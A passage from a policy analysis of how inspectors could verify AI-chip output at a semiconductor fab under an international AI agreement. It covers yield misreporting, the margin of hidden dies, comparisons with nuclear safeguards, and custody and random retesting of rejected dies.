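The stock inside a fab is also easier to count. Operators at Rokkasho have to estimate the plutonium in pipes and tanks while the plant runs. A fab moves its wafers in carriers, usually 25 at a time, and its software records where each carrier is. Even with 80,000 unfinished wafers on site, inspectors would have about 3,200 carriers to check.

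An honest fab should therefore have almost no material unaccounted for. Staff may drop a wafer and forget to log it, but such mistakes should be rare enough to investigate one at a time, as the IAEA does when a fuel assembly is missing. A missing wafer from the example fab would hold about 32 good dies.

The accounts are less exact after dicing. The fab or its packaging company tracks good dies because it needs them, but rejects are worthless, so it has little reason to track them individually. If it weighed the rejects in drums instead, they would become what nuclear safeguards call bulk material. A 1% weighing error could then hide 57,600 dies a year, any of which could be good.

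Rejects also matter far more to a fab's accounts than waste does to a plutonium plant's. Japan attributed only about 1.5% of the plutonium received at Tokai to liquid waste, while 60% of all dies at the example fab are rejects, so the reject count is an unusually powerful "MUF tuner".

Whether a diverted die leaves a gap in the accounts depends on whether the fab must keep its rejects. If the fab can write them off as soon as they fail the test, it can declare a good die dead and remove it without leaving a gap. If it must store rejects as part of the closing stock, removing 480,000 good dies recorded as rejects leaves the stock 480,000 short. A count would reveal the shortage unless the fab had replaced the missing dies with dead ones or blank pieces of silicon.

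The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a strict rule of the second kind. It treats broken and defective AI chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and it bans salvaging parts from them without permission. If the same rule applied to dies, the example fab would have to keep about 16,000 new rejects a day in its inventory records until inspectors had watched it destroy them. In return, inspectors would no longer need to know which of the destroyed dies had worked.

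### Why sigma-MUF does not describe the uncertainty

Suppose the fab moves 480,000 good dies from G to R. The right-hand side of the equation still adds up to the same total, so the material unaccounted for remains zero and the 3.29-sigma rule for detecting a loss would not detect the move.

Sigma-MUF describes unintentional errors, whereas a dishonest fab misreports deliberately and always in the same direction. If the fab knows which yields inspectors will accept, it can declare one just inside the limit.

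Uncertainty about the yield can hide far more dies than random variation around a known yield. If inspectors knew that each of the 9.6 million dies independently had a 40% chance of working, the standard deviation of the year's good dies would be about 1,500. Multiplying that by 3.29 gives a detectable shortfall of 5,000 dies, or 0.13% of declared output. If the yield might be 45% instead, the possible shortfall is almost a hundred times larger.

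False entries also add up differently from measurement errors. Suppose the fab hides 480,000 good dies by understating its yield, 40,000 by falsely reporting wafers as scrapped, and 100,000 by inflating its opening stock. If these were independent random errors, their squares would add, giving a combined error of about 492,000. Because the fab chose all three in its own favour, they add directly, to 620,000.

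The hidden margin is therefore a worst case, not a probability. An honest fab and a dishonest one have the same margin if they make the same declaration and face the same inspectors. A government can use the margin to judge how much a rival could gain by cheating, but not how likely it is that the rival is cheating. Probabilities become useful again if inspectors retest a random sample of the rejects, because the main error then comes from their own sampling.

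### The hidden margin over one year

If inspectors have verified only the wafer starts and the number of dies on each wafer, the hidden margin is all 5.76 million dies declared as rejects. A more realistic yield ceiling of 56% cuts the margin to 1.54 million dies, still 40% of declared output.

Knowing the yield helps much more. Each percentage point of yield equals 96,000 dies a year at this fab, so if inspectors know the true yield is within 5 points of the declared 40%, the fab can hide at most 480,000 dies, or 12.5% of its declared output. The same 5 points would be 25% of declared output at a fab with a 20% yield and about 6% at one with an 80% yield.

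The number of dies a fab can hide also depends on how inspectors use their yield estimate. Suppose they independently estimate the yield at 35% to 45% and accept any declaration in that range. A fab with a true yield of 45% could then declare 35% and hide 960,000 dies, twice as many as before. Inspectors could prevent this by assuming a 45% yield when they count dies against the fab's quota, whatever the fab declared. An honest fab with a 40% yield would then lose 480,000 dies of its quota, so it would have a reason to help the inspectors narrow the range.

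An exact yield figure can still leave a large margin if it counts only perfect dies. On the illustrative 25-core die from the section on binning, 40% of dies are perfect but 69% have at least 20 working cores. The example fab could truthfully declare its 3.84 million perfect dies and keep another 2.78 million partly working ones undeclared, which is nearly six times the margin from a 5-point error in yield.

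Unfinished wafers complicate the balance because production takes months. If it takes eight months, as JP Morgan estimates for Ascend dies at SMIC, a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month has up to 80,000 in progress. Those wafers hold 6.4 million gross dies, of which 2.56 million will work at a 40% yield. That is two-thirds of a year's declared output. If production takes three months, as JP Morgan estimates for similar processes at TSMC, the fab would have 960,000 good dies in progress.

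In a steady year this stock of unfinished wafers adds nothing to the hidden margin, because as many wafers leave the line as enter it. But if an agreement covers only wafers started after it takes effect, the balance would omit all 2.56 million good dies in progress, more than five times the margin from a 5-point error in yield. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the unfinished wafers on the agreement's first day.

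The delay can also make an honest fab look suspicious. Suppose the fab had been starting 5,000 wafers a month and doubled that in January. For the next eight months its output would still come from the smaller batches, so it would finish 80,000 wafers in the year while starting 120,000. An inspector who divided the year's 2.56 million good dies by the 9.6 million gross dies started would get a yield of 27%, though the true figure was 40%. A dishonest fab could exploit the same delay by claiming that missing dies were still on the line. To test that claim, inspectors would have to count the wafers there.

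### From dies to computing capacity

A hidden die is useful only in a finished accelerator. With two dies in each 910C and a 75% packaging yield, 480,000 hidden dies would make 180,000 working accelerators.

The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Tom's Hardware puts the capacity of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend processors, at roughly 300,000 trillion operations per second. That is about 780 trillion per processor, or 0.79 H100-equivalents. At that rate, one H100-equivalent requires about 3.4 good dies, after allowing for packaging losses.

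The fab's declared output of 3.84 million dies equals 1.14 million H100-equivalents by the same conversion. The table shows how much output the fab could hide.

| What inspectors know besides wafer starts and gross dies | Hidden dies | Share of declared output | Working accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.76 million | 150% | 2.16 million | 1.7 million |
| Perfect dies exactly, partly working dies not at all | 2.78 million | 73% | 1.04 million | About 800,000 |
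| Yield is at most 56% | 1.54 million | 40% | 576,000 | 455,000 |
| Yield to within 5 points | 480,000 | 12.5% | 180,000 | 142,000 |
| Yield to within 2 points | 192,000 | 5% | 72,000 | 57,000 |
| Yield to within 1 point | 96,000 | 2.5% | 36,000 | 28,000 |

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could, for a while, limit how many hidden dies become accelerators. Packaging 480,000 hidden dies as 910Cs would take 1.92 million stacks of this memory. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, so Huawei would need almost all of them and would have too few left for its declared accelerators.

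That protection may not last. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They say Samsung shipped 7 million of them in December 2024, in the few weeks between the announcement of new export controls and the date companies had to comply. A government that expected an agreement could stockpile memory in the same way. It could also store the hidden dies until memory became easier to get, or use them in a product that needs a more common type of memory.

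The results are similar for the smaller die of the Ascend 950. A wafer holds 143 of these 400 mm² dies, so the same 120,000 wafers carry 17.2 million. The defect density that gives the 910C's die a yield of about 40% gives this one 57%, or 9.8 million good dies. If only wafer starts and gross dies are verified, the hidden margin is 7.4 million dies, or 75% of declared output. If the yield is also known to within 5 percentage points, the margin falls to 858,000 dies, or about 9%.

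Converting those dies into computing capacity is less certain. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 implies that each accelerator in the 950 series is worth about half an H100, if the 910Cs in the forecast are worth 0.79 each. With two dies per accelerator and the same 75% packaging yield, 858,000 dies would provide about 161,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 142,000 for the older die. Tom's Hardware says the 950PR performs between the H100 and the H200, which would at least double the figure, but the article doesn't specify the measure. Switching to smaller dies therefore reduces the margin as a share of output but not in absolute terms.

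### How small the margin has to be

The IAEA can define a significant quantity of plutonium because it knows roughly how much it takes to make a bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent. Published proposals contain several thresholds that could serve as one, but they differ by a factor of thousands.

The lowest threshold comes from the draft treaty, which would require states to keep any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The draft would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which 16 H100s would take two years to reach at half their peak speed in an 8-bit format. Its numbers are best guesses, and the draft suggests that the chip threshold might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents.

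*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) implies a higher threshold. It studies rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, a scale chosen so that states could oversee the most advanced AI development without intruding on smaller projects. That scale suggests how many hidden chips would matter, though it isn't a limit on how many a state may hide.

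The third candidate is the size of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find, about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten take this from a single analysis, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. They also list two proposed limits on computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban systems above 10¹⁹ operations per second (about 10,000 H100s), and Aguirre would ban those above 10²⁰ (about 100,000).

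The next table converts these thresholds into dies at the example fab. The last column shows how long each amount of hardware would take to finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations at half its peak speed. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic, because Tom's Hardware reports that the 950PR is the only Chinese processor that supports the faster 8-bit format. Large clusters often run at less than half their peak speed, so actual training would often take longer.

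| Possible significant quantity | H100-equivalents | Good dies needed | Error in yield that would hide them | Time to a banned training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring limit in the draft treaty | 16 | 54 | 0.0006 points | 4 years |
| "Thousands" of chips, taken as 3,000 | 3,000 | 10,100 | 0.11 points | 8 days |
| Satellite detection, or Miotti and colleagues' ban | 10,000 | 34,000 | 0.35 points | 2.3 days |
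| Aguirre's ban | 100,000 | 338,000 | 3.5 points | 6 hours |

Yield accounting can't detect the loss of 54 dies, which is fewer than the good dies on two of the fab's 120,000 wafers a year. If an inspectorate took the draft treaty's limit as its significant quantity, the fab could hide nearly 9,000 significant quantities even if the inspectorate knew the yield to within 5 percentage points. The inspectorate would need another method to find clusters that small.

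If a significant quantity is 10,000 H100-equivalents, the 5-point margin is 14 significant quantities. That is less than the 33 that annual accounts could miss at a large reprocessing plant, but a state would still gain a lot from hiding that much. Getting the margin below one significant quantity would require knowing the yield to within about a third of a percentage point, and no published yield figure for SMIC is nearly that precise.

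The satellite threshold is also a doubtful choice for a significant quantity. It applies to a single building, and a state could spread its 142,000 hidden H100-equivalents over 15 sites, each too small for satellites to find reliably. Baker and colleagues want verification to rule out large scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres. Satellites may miss bigger sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if a state actively conceals its data centres, nobody can rule out hidden ones with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

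The limit can also be set as a share of all chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposed deal between the US and China to track down existing chips and audit the factories that make new ones. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the plan, estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It also calculates that a country secretly developing AI with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

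The plan may be weaker at controlling new chips than at finding existing ones. Inspectors at the example fab would have to know the yield to within 0.6 points to keep hidden production down to 1.5% of declared output. If they knew it only to within 5 points, the fab could hide eight times that share. Auditors who followed every declared chip from the factory to its data centre would not notice, because the fab would have reported the hidden chips as rejects. Astral Codex Ten considers finding existing chips slightly harder than controlling new supply, which it calls easy because so few companies design and make AI chips.

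The share of chips that are unmonitored may not be enough on its own. The draft treaty argues that the danger also comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The number matters more if a fixed amount of computing is enough to build a dangerous system. The share is a better guide if the danger is that one country overtakes another, because the hidden project then has to compete with everyone else's monitored chips.

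Smuggled chips may leave a larger gap in a count of a country's chips than the margin at a fab does. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median is 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. Each year of production at the example fab adds a 5-point margin equal to about 7% of that total. The uncertainty about smuggled chips is more than nine times as large as one year's margin. Even a perfect balance at SMIC would miss these chips, because foreign fabs made them.

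### Whether 5% accuracy is enough

Two states could also agree on something simpler, such as each destroying a fixed share of its AI chips once AI reaches a certain level of capability. Inspectors can confirm much more easily that a chip has been destroyed than that its owner isn't misusing it. But each state would first need a good estimate of how many chips the other had.

Intelligence agencies could plausibly estimate a rival's stock to within 5%, and that would plausibly be enough for a minimal deal. Companies have little reason to falsify their records until an agreement looks likely, so ordinary documents from earlier years should be fairly reliable. Governments could also help each other count during negotiations.

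One reply is that 5% is optimistic. Public forecasts of how many 910Cs Huawei would have in 2025 differed by more than a factor of two, and it isn't clear that intelligence agencies do much better. Another is that China and the US might each distrust production records that the other's companies had created and shared, especially if they had to agree quickly.

The other reply is that even a 5% error is too large if a deal requires destroying most chips. If a state must destroy 90% of its chips but its rival has missed 5% of them, the state can keep the 10% it is allowed plus the uncounted 5%, which is 50% more than the deal intended. (If it destroys 90% of only the chips its rival has counted, it keeps 14.5%, or 45% more than intended.) In a deal to destroy half of all chips, the same error leaves the state with only 5% to 10% more than intended. In a deal to destroy 99%, it would keep about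 six times as many as intended.

Both sides can therefore be right about different deals. A 5% error is tolerable if each state gives up a third or half of its chips, and the states might start with a cut of that size to test each other's honesty. They would need a much more accurate count for a cut deep enough to stop large training runs.

A fab's yield affects the count in the same way. Suppose a deal requires destroying 90% of the accelerators from one year's production, and the rival expects 114,000 H100-equivalents to remain. If the yield is uncertain by 2 percentage points, or 5% of output, 171,000 could remain. If it is uncertain by 5 points, 256,000 could remain, more than twice as many as the rival expects.

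## Inspection methods that could narrow the margin

At the example fab, inspectors who have verified the wafer starts but know the yield only to within 5 percentage points could miss 480,000 good dies a year. Published proposals for inspecting fabs would do little to narrow this margin, because they concentrate on wafers, machines and shipments. Checks on rejected dies would help most. Retesting a few hundred of them a year could reduce the margin to under 30,000 dies, if inspectors could trust the test.

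### What the proposals contain

Baker gives the most detailed list of inspection methods. To catch a fab that under-reports its production, inspectors could put instruments on its chip-making machines or their power supply, look for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials, and watch the exits continuously for undeclared shipments. They could also compare the building with its declared layout to find secret rooms or extra machines. Baker wants to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, and calls the scheme "not a policy suggestion".

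*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspections to determine how many chips a fab makes and what kind. Inspectors could set an upper limit on output from the fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. If one machine exposes 250 wafers an hour for 80% of the year, and each wafer needs 50 exposures, the machine could process about 35,000 wafers a year. Four machines could process 140,000, which is 17% more than the 120,000 wafers the example fab starts. Inspectors could use such a limit to detect a grossly false wafer count, but counting the wafers directly is more accurate.

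*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a limit on the number of chips among the rules that fab inspections could enforce, but doesn't explain how inspectors would count them. The draft treaty would monitor production from fabrication through testing and packaging, and would halt it wherever tracking wasn't feasible, but it leaves the methods to a future annex. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also covers chip fabrication, but its aim is to find out whether new chips come from banned research.

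*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, including cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, as "High", its top rating, and estimates that they would take less than a year to design and implement. It rates tracking raw materials and components as "Medium", with an estimate of one to three years. "High" means only that there is no known major technical obstacle, and every rating assumes political will similar to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote the report, have low confidence in most of the ratings.

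Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, of which six include some form of production tracking but only three include fab inspections. They expect that tracking every chip from fabrication onward, controlling transfers and halting any production that can't be tracked would be sufficient "as of today". This judgement covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. In explaining it, they mention yield once, as a reason TSMC's packaging has no rival.

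These proposals rest on design work and expert judgement, and none describes a trial at a working fab. Wasil and colleagues compiled their methods from earlier literature and informal interviews, a process they describe as unsystematic. None of the proposals explains how inspectors would check a declared yield.

A false yield would pass most of the checks on Baker's list. The instruments would count the right number of wafers, and the purchase records would match that count. Watching the exits could help in principle, but the method comes from missile treaties, where inspectors were looking for missile-sized objects. The 480,000 hidden dies would come to about 1,300 a day, which together weigh 1.6 kg and take up less than a litre. Baker thinks a combination of methods that includes the instruments could detect each attempted violation with at least 90% probability. That is plausible for undeclared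 wafers, but not for good dies the fab has declared as rejects.

### Following each wafer and die

The checks below are original calculations for the example fab, not published results.

Each wafer has a code laser-engraved near its edge, which the fab's machines read to track it. Inspectors could record the code of every blank wafer that enters the line, and record it again when the wafer leaves, whether finished, scrapped or taken as an engineering sample. At 120,000 wafers a year, they would record about 330 codes a day in each direction, which automatic readers could easily do. Comparing the two sets of records would reveal any wafer that went missing or entered the line without being counted.

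A fab could engrave the same code on two wafers and send the duplicate out by another route, so inspectors would need a reader at every exit. They would also have to read the code before packaging, because packaging firms usually grind down the back of the wafer, which removes any code engraved there. Records of blank wafer purchases can't replace this count, because fabs buy many blanks just to test their machines, and a blank can become phone processors as easily as accelerators.

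The maps from wafer sort can be used to account for dies, as the codes are for wafers. A map lists each die's coordinates and test result, and often the type of failure. Inspectors should have the maps before they choose which dies to check, so that the fab can't change an entry once it knows their choice. If the fab considers the maps secret, it could instead give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short string that no longer matches if anyone alters the map. It would then reveal a map only when inspectors picked that wafer.

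Once the maps are fixed, the fab has declared the status of 5.76 million individual dies as well as an overall yield of 40%. Inspectors can test any of these claims, such as the claim that the die in the fourth row and seventh column of a particular wafer is dead.

Inspectors could also compare the maps with the defect scans that the fab makes during production. If the fab had to submit those scans as it made them, then to hide good dies it would have to choose them weeks in advance and add false defects in the right places. The comparison can raise suspicion but can't prove fraud, because fabs scan only some of their wafers and many dead dies have no visible defect.

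### Custody of the rejects

The draft treaty already requires witnessed destruction of broken chips. Extending this requirement to every reject would remove the part of the margin that comes from false test results and undeclared partly working dies.

The packaging process makes it easier to keep custody of rejected dies. After dicing, the dies sit on adhesive tape stretched across a ring. A machine uses the map to pick off the good dies and leaves the rejects, so the tape becomes a physical copy of the map. The tape from an average wafer at the example fab should have 32 gaps and 48 dies. If someone has also taken eight rejects, it will have 40 gaps. Inspectors could count the gaps using a camera above the machine, then put the tape in a sealed container labelled with the wafer's code.

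To avoid detection by the camera, the fab would have to fill the extra gaps. Blank pieces of silicon are easy to recognise under a microscope because they have no circuits. Dead dies of the same design would look right, but each recorded dead die has to be on its own tape. The fab would therefore need unrecorded dies, perhaps from scrapped wafers or engineering samples, so both have to go into custody too.

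Baker suggests two ways to stop a state from diverting discarded chips. Inspectors and unattended cameras could watch their destruction, or the state could be required to store them until they are obsolete. Storage space isn't a serious problem. A year's rejects contain about 3 cubic metres of silicon and weigh 7 tonnes, although the tapes and rings would take up much more room.

Destroying rejected dies is safer than sealing them, because a government that left the agreement could break the seals and package the usable dies into accelerators. In the illustration from the section on binning, 2.78 million of the fab's 5.76 million rejects have at least 20 working cores, enough for about a million accelerators.

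The main difficulty with custody is the access it requires. Inspectors would have to follow 330 tapes a day, often at a packaging firm away from the fab, and a single unwatched route would undermine the system. Random retesting requires less access. Inspectors can do it after wafer sort and before dicing, while all 80 dies are still on the wafer, so the rejects need to stay intact only briefly.

### Retesting a random sample

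Suppose inspectors choose 600 rejects at random over a year, test them and find none usable. If a share u of all the rejects were usable, the chance of that result would be (1 − u)⁶⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when u is 0.5%. The inspectors could therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of the 5.76 million rejects, or 28,800 dies, were usable.

That is 0.75% of the fab's declared output, equivalent to knowing the yield to within 0.3 percentage points. The hidden margin falls from 142,000 H100-equivalents, at a 5-point yield uncertainty, to about 8,500. No published yield figure or yield model is nearly that accurate.

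To plan a sample, inspectors can start from the number of hidden dies they want to catch. Baker gives a formula for checking chips in data centres that works equally well for rejects. For one year's sample, it is:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here n is the number of rejects retested, p is the chance of finding at least one hidden good die, M is the number of hidden good dies and N is the total number of rejects. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20,000 hidden good dies among 5.76 million rejects, inspectors need to retest about 860 of them.

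| Hidden good dies | Equivalent | Share of rejects | Retests for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480,000 | 5-point error in yield | 8.3% | 35 |
| 57,600 | 1.5% of declared output | 1% | 300 |
| 34,000 | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 0.59% | 510 |
| 20,000 | 5,900 H100-equivalents | 0.35% | 860 |
| 10,100 | 3,000 H100-equivalents | 0.18% | 1,700 |
| 54 | 16 H100-equivalents | 0.0009% | 320,000 |

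The samples are small because the fab has to hide a great many dies to gain anything, unlike someone diverting two spent fuel assemblies from a pond. The last row is the exception, because sampling can't enforce a limit as low as the draft treaty's 16 H100-equivalents at any reasonable cost.

These numbers depend on choosing each die independently. Testing every reject on a few wafers would be more convenient but a much weaker check. Suppose the fab hides its 20,000 good dies by declaring 625 wafers, each with 32 good dies, completely dead. Inspectors who retested every reject on 18 randomly chosen wafers would also test about 860 dies but have only a 9% chance of picking any of those 625 wafers. They should instead take one die from each of 860 wafers and separately examine any wafer with an unusually low yield. If they spread the retests evenly over the year, the fab gains nothing by concentrating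 the hidden dies in one month.

The formula also assumes an error-free test. If the test detected only 80% of good dies, inspectors would need about 1,080 retests instead of 860.

Errors in the other direction are harder to deal with. An honest fab will reject some dies that pass a second test, for instance because a needle on the probe card made poor contact the first time. If 1% of honest rejects passed on retest, a sample of 860 would contain about nine such dies, so finding one usable die would not prove that the fab was hiding any. Inspectors would need more than 10,000 retests to have a 95% chance of detecting 20,000 hidden dies in addition to these, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

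The agreement could avoid this problem by counting usable rejects against the fab's quota, whatever the fab's reason for rejecting them. If nine of 860 sampled rejects passed a retest, inspectors could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 105,000 of the year's rejects were usable, and add that number to the declared output. The addition would be 2.7% of declared output, so an honest fab would lose little of its quota and could reduce the loss by retesting its own rejects first.

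### Comparing yields across products

Inspectors could also check whether a fab's declared yields for dies of different sizes fit a single defect density. The check is weak when one die is much smaller than the other. Suppose the fab makes accelerator dies of 665 mm² with a true yield of 40%, alongside phone processors of 137 mm². Under the Poisson model, the phone processors should yield 83%. If the fab declares 35% for the accelerator dies, it only has to declare 81% for the phone processors to pass the check. Understating the accelerator yield by five points and the phone yield by two would hide 480,000 accelerator dies a year.

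Phone sales offer some independent evidence of how many good phone processors were made, but outsiders can't count phones, unsold stock and wafers precisely enough to notice a two-point difference. Even honestly reported figures may not match, because systematic losses differ between designs and the prediction depends on the yield model.

Comparing yields over time may be more useful, especially if inspectors can see test records from before the negotiations began. Yield normally improves as engineers learn, so inspectors should ask questions if it falls just as an agreement takes effect. But a fab could instead stop reporting its improvements, and its records would then show no suspicious change. Consistency checks are therefore best for deciding where to retest more dies.

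### Cost, secrecy and control of the test

Retesting 860 dies a year would add less than 0.01% to the example fab's testing work, since it already tests 9.6 million. Staffing also looks manageable. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs, whereas the IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. But Baker's cost estimate assumes that inspectors can verify production without interrupting it, and Baker says costs could otherwise be much higher. Inspectors should be able to avoid interruptions by reading codes and drawing samples between production steps. Full custody of the rejects would cost more, because it needs people or cameras at every step through packaging.

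The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. A foundry's customers could use its yield to bargain over prices, and its competitors would learn how mature its process is. The US government could use SMIC's yield to judge how well its export controls were working. Harack, Trager and colleagues make the general point in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the transparency a state needs to show compliance may make it less secure. They consider this tradeoff the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

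Inspectors can limit what they learn by seeing only the fingerprints of most maps and the results for a few hundred dies. That protects the details but not the yield, which anyone with the wafer starts, the dies per wafer and the number of good dies can calculate. An inspectorate could keep those figures confidential and tell other governments only whether the fab had complied, but those governments would then have to trust the inspectorate. States have accepted more sensitive disclosures than these. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

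The hardest problem is that the fab and the chip's designer control the test, since they supply the probe card, the test program and the pass limits. If the program reports every die on the inspectors' list as dead whatever its condition, 600 clean results are not evidence that those dies are dead. The 95% confidence accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that the test is rigged.

Inspectors could mix dies that the fab has declared good into the sample without telling the operator which they are. This would expose a test program that fails every die. But a program could recognise individual dies by their electronic serial numbers, if each has one, or by looking up their positions on the wafer. The designer could also use hardware metering against the inspectors by building in a lock that makes a good die appear dead until it receives a secret input. If the fab had already unlocked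 the dies it declared good, those would pass and the good dies it was hiding would fail.

Inspectors could check for a lock by sending some of the failed dies to an independent laboratory to look for a physical cause. If the laboratory repeatedly found no fault, they would have strong grounds for suspicion, although this kind of analysis misses some real faults. The work is also slow, destroys the die, and exposes the design to people the designer may not trust. Reviewing the design before production could reveal a lock earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes such reviews, along with tests of randomly selected chips, to confirm that agreed on-chip controls are present and have no back doors.

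Inspectors could also interview the engineers at both companies who would know the true yield. Wasil and colleagues favour regular interviews because a determined government might block employees from contacting inspectors on their own. Scher proposes anonymous channels, rewards and asylum for informants and their families. The rewards are modelled on a US securities programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher designed these measures to uncover secret AI projects, but they would work just as well for exposing a false yield. They would be least reliable where a government ordered the deception and could punish anyone who revealed it.

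Nobody has published a test of how well a fab could deceive inspectors in this way. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to evade a verification scheme and another tries to detect the evasion. A willing chipmaker could run one on its own rejects. One group would relabel some good dies as failures and rig the test program, while another group tried to find those dies.
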